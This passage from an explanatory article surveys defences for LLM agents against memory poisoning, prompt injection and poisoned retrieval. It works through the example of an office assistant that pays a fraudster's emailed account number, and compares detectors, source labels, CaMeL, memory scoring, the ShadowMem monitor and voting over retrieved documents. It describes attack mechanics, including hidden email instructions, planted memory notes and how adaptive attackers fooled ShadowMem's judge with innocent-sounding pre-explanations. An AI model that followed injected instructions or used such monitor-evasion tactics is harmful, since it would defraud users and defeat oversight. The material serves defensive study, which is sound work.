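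No detector can tell from an email alone whether a new account number is genuine. *SMSR* (2026) formalizes this as a theorem about deterministic filters that decide from a memory's content and the current query. No such filter can guarantee keeping out every harmful entry against an attacker with unlimited resources. The proof assumes that some fluent text lies close to any query's vector, so the attacker can always get an entry retrieved. That assumption alone doesn't ensure that the same entry also passes the filter and misleads the model. For instance, a filter that blocked every account number would stop this fraud, but it would make the memory much less useful to Dana.

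A filter without a worst-case guarantee can still stop known attacks. *MEMSAD* (2026) combined three checks and caught every MINJA attack in its test, with a false-alarm rate of at most 4%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports that MINJA's creators found moderation tools and memory cleaning ineffective because the attack's queries contain plausible reasoning. An anomaly detector can evidently catch text that moderation tools miss. Attackers who can test new wording against the detector are harder to stop.

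### Labelling the source

Another approach is to tell the model where a piece of text came from. *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, a conference talk by Argha, an engineer at the software company Arcade.dev, describes software that adds a warning to stored text, telling the agent that another agent wrote it and that it may be out of date. In controlled testing, such warnings cut one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The talk's abstract doesn't define that class, name the models or give the number of trials, and it acknowledges that some kinds of attack remain unsolved.

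AAIF, which is promoting the conference, calls this both a large improvement and "a terrible security boundary". The warning is more text in the same sequence of tokens, so the model can ignore it.

Labels can also have no effect. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, tested markers around tool results against an injection attack that spreads its instructions over several results. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with or without the markers. With markers, its success rate fell from 92.9% to 85.7% on Llama 3.3 but rose from 92.9% to 96.4% on Qwen3. The researchers chose these models because they are easy to attack, so labels may work more reliably on newer models.

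Asking the user to confirm an action may not help if the question leaves out the source of the information. Princeton University reports that in the ElizaOS research, the agent would ask for permission but still offer the attacker's address as the default. If the assistant asks Dana, "Pay Harrow Paper £1,840?", she will probably say yes. She could better judge the request if the assistant added that the account number came from Tuesday's email and differs from the one in the supplier record.

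Labels are more useful when ordinary software acts on them. Argha's design also records who wrote each entry and when, and stores a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the files the entry describes. If the supplier form has changed since the assistant made its note, the hashes won't match, and software can reject the note without relying on the model's judgment.

### Enforcing rules outside the model

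Information-flow control applies this idea to everything an agent does. Software labels each piece of data and blocks any flow that breaks a policy. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels keep sensitive data, such as the firm's salaries, from people who aren't authorised to see it. Integrity labels keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions, such as payments, that need trustworthy inputs.

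The simplest version gives the whole context one label, combined from the labels of everything in it. Once the model reads one email from outside the firm, the whole context counts as untrusted. A strict policy would then block every payment for the rest of the session, so an assistant that pays emailed invoices could hardly work.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this by never showing the email to the model that makes the plan. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes. In that pattern, a privileged model plans and issues tool calls but doesn't read untrusted data directly, while a quarantined model reads that data but can't issue tool calls.

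For Dana's request to pay this week's invoice from Harrow Paper, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads Dana's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program:

```
email   = search_inbox("Harrow Paper", "this week")
invoice = extract(email, ["amount", "account"])
pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

2. Ordinary software runs the program. The search returns an email, and the software attaches a record of where it came from and who may receive it. CaMeL calls such records capabilities.
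3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount and an account number. The software attaches the email's record to both.
4. Before the payment runs, the software compares the records attached to the amount and the account number with the policy for the payment tool.

The email might also contain a hidden instruction to forward Dana's inbox. Even if the quarantined model treats that instruction as legitimate, it can only fill in two fields, and no step in the program forwards anything.

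### What CaMeL guarantees

The protection depends on three premises:

1. The plan comes only from the trusted request.
2. Untrusted text enters the program only as values.
3. Policies check where those values go before a tool uses them.

If all three hold and the software has no bugs, text in an email can't add a tool call or send data anywhere the policy forbids. This protection doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack, so new wording doesn't help the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports strong results on AgentDojo for both CaMeL and FIDES, another system that combines the dual-LLM pattern with information-flow control.

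But the premises don't guarantee that the values are true. A fraudster can email an invoice in Harrow Paper's name with a false account number. Dana has asked the assistant to pay the invoice, the number enters as a value, and the policy may well let emails supply account numbers, since invoices normally arrive by email. If it does, all three premises hold and the assistant pays the fraudster.

| Policy for the account number | False number in an email | Genuine new number in an email |
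|---|---|---|
| Accept it from any source | The fraudster is paid | Harrow Paper is paid |
| Accept it only from the supplier record | The payment stops | The payment stops until somebody updates the record |
| Ask Dana if it comes from an email | The outcome depends on Dana | Harrow Paper is paid once she confirms |

The second policy is probably right for a firm with regular suppliers. It moves the risk to the supplier record, which fewer people can edit than can email Dana. But the policy adds very little protection if the firm automatically copies details from emailed forms into that record.

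The first premise is harder to meet when a request is open-ended. If Dana says, "Deal with whatever Harrow Paper needs this week", the privileged model can't write a complete plan until something has read the letters. It could plan branches in advance, such as paying if a letter is an invoice and drafting a reply if it is a question. The sender would then influence which branch runs, but only among those the model had planned. The privileged model could instead read the letter and make a new plan, but that plan would no longer be based only on Dana's request.

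Tool descriptions are another weak point. The privileged model needs a description of what each tool does, so a malicious description could influence its plan before any email arrives, and keeping emails away from the model doesn't prevent this.

*The LLMbda Calculus* notes that information-flow systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers need to examine those exceptions most closely. It also calls the fixed division between two models rigid. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes more flexible alternatives. One lets agents process untrusted data freely but blocks particular dangerous destinations, and another has a second model write the policy from the user's request. With the second approach, Dana doesn't have to write rules, but the software will enforce a bad rule from the model as strictly as a good one.

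In later work, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses this kind of control against privacy leaks, and *SPA* applies it to agents that keep information between requests. Such agents must keep the labels for as long as they keep the data. If Monday's session saves an account number from an email and Friday's session loads it without its label, the planner receives outside text as though it were the agent's own knowledge.

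### Guarding memory

Dash and colleagues recommend checking what an agent saves to memory, however the text gets there. They suggest precise rules for what the agent may store, a record of where each entry came from, summaries that keep trusted and untrusted material separate, and inspection of stored entries. Their experiments show the need for these measures but don't test them.

Writing a good rule is harder than it looks. The strictest defence by Torres and colleagues cut most attack rates sharply, as described earlier, and it has a simpler version in which a language model gives each candidate memory four scores between 0 and 1. Here $u$ is how useful the memory will be, $r$ is how reliable the information is, $o$ is how well identified the source is, and $t$ is the type of memory, from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction. Ordinary code then calculates

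$$U=0.6u+0.4r,\qquad V=t(1-o)$$

and saves the memory only if its usefulness $U$ is above 0.4 and its vulnerability $V$ is below 0.6. The table applies the published scoring guide to three invented emails, assuming that the model rates each one as useful.

| Email | $u$ | $r$ | $o$ | $t$ | $U$ | $V$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gives a false account number for Harrow Paper | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Save |
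| A stranger says to copy all invoices to an outside address | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Reject |
| A known client says the same | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Save |

The formula scores instructions as risky and facts as safe, so a false account number gets a vulnerability score of zero no matter who sent it. Torres and colleagues' strictest version and their check on retrieved memories should do better, because both can reject a fact from an untrusted source.

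A record of where each memory came from can also affect which memories the agent retrieves. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) examined a system that lowers the search score of entries from untrusted sources. The penalty as shipped was too small to matter. Accuracy was 31.7% with the defence and 30.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A larger penalty caused the opposite problem. Similarity had a weight of 0.45 in the search score and trust a weight of 0.35, and the trust ratings of internal and untrusted entries differed by 0.7. To outrank an internal entry, an untrusted one therefore had to be more similar to the query by at least

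$$\frac{0.35\times0.7}{0.45}\approx0.544$$

This is a large gap on a scale where identical vectors score 1. In a store of 250 rounds of conversation, some internal entry was always similar enough to the query to outrank the untrusted ones. When the evidence needed for the answers carried the untrusted label, accuracy fell from 85.83% to 4.17%. *Utility Under Attack* recommends capping the share of retrieved text from untrusted sources instead. A cap would stop planted notes from filling most of Dana's search results, though a single false account number might still appear among them.

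Memory entries should record their scope as well as their source. In the study by Yang, Li et al., the colleague who asked for rounded costs was a legitimate user, so the rounding rule would have passed a source check. A note that the rule applied only to that colleague's request could have kept it out of other people's work.

New entries from outside could also go into quarantine until somebody confirms them. Until then, the assistant could mention Harrow Paper's new account number to Dana but not pay into that account. AAIF draws the same distinction between memory that helps write an explanation and memory that authorises a change to a live system.

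Expiry dates would help with notes that have become outdated. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) recommends a forgetting policy for every file an agent always loads. This advice comes from one team's experience with its own system, and the team says it ran no controlled experiment on the harm. A fixed expiry date would also delete rules that are still valid, such as the one on second approvals.

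*MemAudit* (2026) looks for poisoned entries already in memory by checking for unusual structure and estimating which entries caused a bad result. A-MemGuard, an earlier defence, looks for memories that are inconsistent with the others. Torres and colleagues point out that A-MemGuard compares lines of reasoning, and a stored fact such as an account number contains no reasoning to compare. Gao and colleagues found that checks on single entries also have trouble with records that are harmful only in combination.

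### Watching the whole run

A monitor can follow the run as a whole and judge each action in the light of what came before. Passing it the full history at every step would be expensive, and early warning signs could get lost. The defence by Wang and colleagues, ShadowMem, keeps a second memory for security alone, which the agent never sees:

$$m_t=M(m_{t-1},s_{t-1}),\qquad d_t=J(a_t\mid m_t)$$

After each step, a memory manager updates a short record of the user's intentions and anything suspicious. A judge then uses the record to approve or reject the agent's next action before it runs. One small model, Qwen3-4B, does both jobs after special training.

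In one example, a user asks the agent to find a confidential strategy document, then look up an outside contact, then email the document to that person. Each request is ordinary office work. The judge approves the first two steps but blocks the email because the record shows that the document is confidential and that the contact works for a possible competitor.

Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem on attacks of this kind that had all worked on an undefended agent. With ShadowMem, 8.3% of the attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. With a trained judge that read the raw history, 16.7% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 77.8% of harmless tasks. The judge also added nearly twice as many tokens as ShadowMem. These samples are small. Only 18 harmless tasks were kept out of training, so 94.4% means 17 tasks. The attack success rates are all multiples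 of about 4.2%, which suggests 24 attacks, two of which succeeded against ShadowMem.

Training was essential. Without it, the combination of memory manager and judge stopped every attack by blocking everything, including all the harmless tasks.

They also tested the injection attack that spreads its instructions over several tool results. In each cell of this table, the first figure is how often the attack succeeded, and the second is the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack.

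| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% / 62.2% | 92.9% / 75.7% | 92.9% / 86.5% |
| PI-Detector | 35.7% / 24.3% | 16.1% / 29.7% | 3.6% / 24.3% |
| MELON | 0.0% / 56.8% | 78.6% / 75.7% | 58.9% / 75.7% |
| IPIGuard | 0.0% / 56.8% | 3.6% / 73.0% | 1.8% / 78.4% |
| ShadowMem | 0.0% / 59.5% | 0.0% / 73.0% | 0.0% / 86.5% |

ShadowMem's training data included the same attack used in the test, in the same simulated banking and Slack environments, though the test cases were new. Its excellent results in the table are therefore good evidence that a small model can learn to watch for a known attack, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

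Wang and colleagues tested the defence against attackers who knew about it. Attacks on the memory manager and judge together succeeded 12.5% of the time. The success rate rose to 25.0% when the attacker could read both the security record and the judge's reasons, and used a coding agent running GPT-5.5 to rewrite failed attempts.

One of those successes involved a request to delete a confidential document. The attacker gave an innocent explanation in advance for each thing the monitor would notice, such as that the file was an old export and the approved copy was safe elsewhere. Nothing in the run contradicted this, so the judge approved the deletion. The made-up refund approval that Dana's assistant might receive and the false claim that Harrowmere Supplies has joined the Harrow Paper group work the same way. A monitor needs access to outside records to check such claims.

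Wang and colleagues also exclude memory poisoning from the scope of their defence. ShadowMem tracks a single run, so it wouldn't connect a statement saved in May with a payment in June. Extending the record over several months would require compressing it further, which is risky. When Wang and colleagues penalised long records more heavily in training, attack success rose to 20.8% and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 83.3%.

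### Combining retrieved documents

Retrieval defences can assume that some documents are false and try to limit their influence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model respond to each retrieved document separately and then combines the responses, so a planted document can't affect the responses based on the others.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, it guaranteed a correct answer no matter what a limited number of planted documents contained. In tests, it cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection from over 90% to about 10%. The language models tested were small or old, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5.

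The guarantee depends on the word "limited". Suppose the system takes a simple vote among $k$ documents, $k'$ of them planted, and every genuine document supports the right answer. The right answer wins only if

$$k'<\frac{k}{2}$$

Newer methods look for a central point instead of taking a vote, but they similarly assume that most documents are honest. *RAGSentinel* (2026) finds this point among the document vectors to estimate what the honest majority supports. *PRA-RAG* (2026) looks for a centre that covers the majority. With Mistral-7B on one data set, PRA-RAG held PoisonedRAG to a 1% success rate while answering 62% of questions correctly. Its comparison with other defences used eight documents, of which 20% (one or two) were planted.

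Dana's search for Harrow Paper's bank details returned five chunks, three of which were planted notes. A vote would select the fraudster's number, and a method that discards outliers might remove the genuine supplier form. Either defence could be worse than none, because a model that read all five chunks together might notice the conflict.

Most of the documents can also be honest but out of date. If Harrow Paper changed banks last month, the folder may hold one new form and four letters with the old account number, so a majority vote would pick the old number. For this question, one reliable source is better than a vote among any number of documents. Reading documents separately also makes it harder to answer questions whose answers are spread across several of them.

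Tran and colleagues include traceback, a search for the documents responsible for a bad answer, among the stages at which a RAG system can defend itself. Traceback could help Dana's firm clean up its folder after a wrong payment, but it wouldn't recover the money.

### Starting again with less

An agent's own mistakes show no sign of an attacker, and they come from a source that any policy would mark as trusted. Past errors can make new ones more likely, so removing them from the context with a clean restart should help, as shorter histories did in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

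Waiting for contamination to fade is less reliable. In ten runs with Llama 3.1 8B, Wang found that planted preferences and instructions still affected every run ten turns later. The share of runs affected by an invented persona fell from 90% to 10%, and the model corrected false facts itself. GPT-4o-mini also corrected false facts, but two Qwen2.5 coding models did not.

Keeping contexts short can also help when nothing in them is false. AAIF cites work by Drew Breunig showing that agents get worse as they accumulate tool results, history and conflicting sources. AAIF recommends choosing what to include for each task instead of relying on ever larger context windows.

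But a restart discards useful text along with the errors. Suppose Dana's assistant has just paid Harrow Paper £1,480 instead of £1,840. If it restarts with no history, it may not know about that payment and may send another £1,840. If it restarts from its own summary, the invoice may be wrongly listed there as paid in full. It is safer for software to supply Dana's original request, the invoice and the bank's list of payments. The assistant can then work out that £360 is still due.

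This works because the bank keeps its own record of what happened, but much of an agent's work leaves no such record. A restart might also lose an error message that explained how to fix a failed step, or a restriction that Dana mentioned an hour ago. Clearing the context doesn't clear long-term memory or instruction files, so a mistake the agent has already saved there will return in the next session.

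### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Stage it protects | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Text entering the context or memory | Plausible false statements, and wording designed to avoid detection | False alarms, from under 1% to over 50% on MPBench before retraining |
| Source label in the prompt | The model's reading of the text | Anything the model believes despite the label | A little extra text |
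| CaMeL and similar flow control | Tool calls | False values that the policy accepts | Writing policies, and difficulty with open-ended requests |
| Memory rules and records of origin | Saving and retrieving memories | False facts from trusted sources, and records that do harm only together | Lost updates, or more questions for the user |
| ShadowMem | Actions within one run | Claims that nothing in the run contradicts, and memories poisoned earlier | Roughly 3,000 to 7,000 extra tokens per task, and some blocked harmless tasks |
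| Robust combination of documents | Answers from retrieved text | A planted or outdated majority | Extra processing, and weaker answers when the evidence is spread out |
| Clean restart | The next attempt or session | Errors in summaries, memory and files | Lost details, and the risk of repeating finished work |
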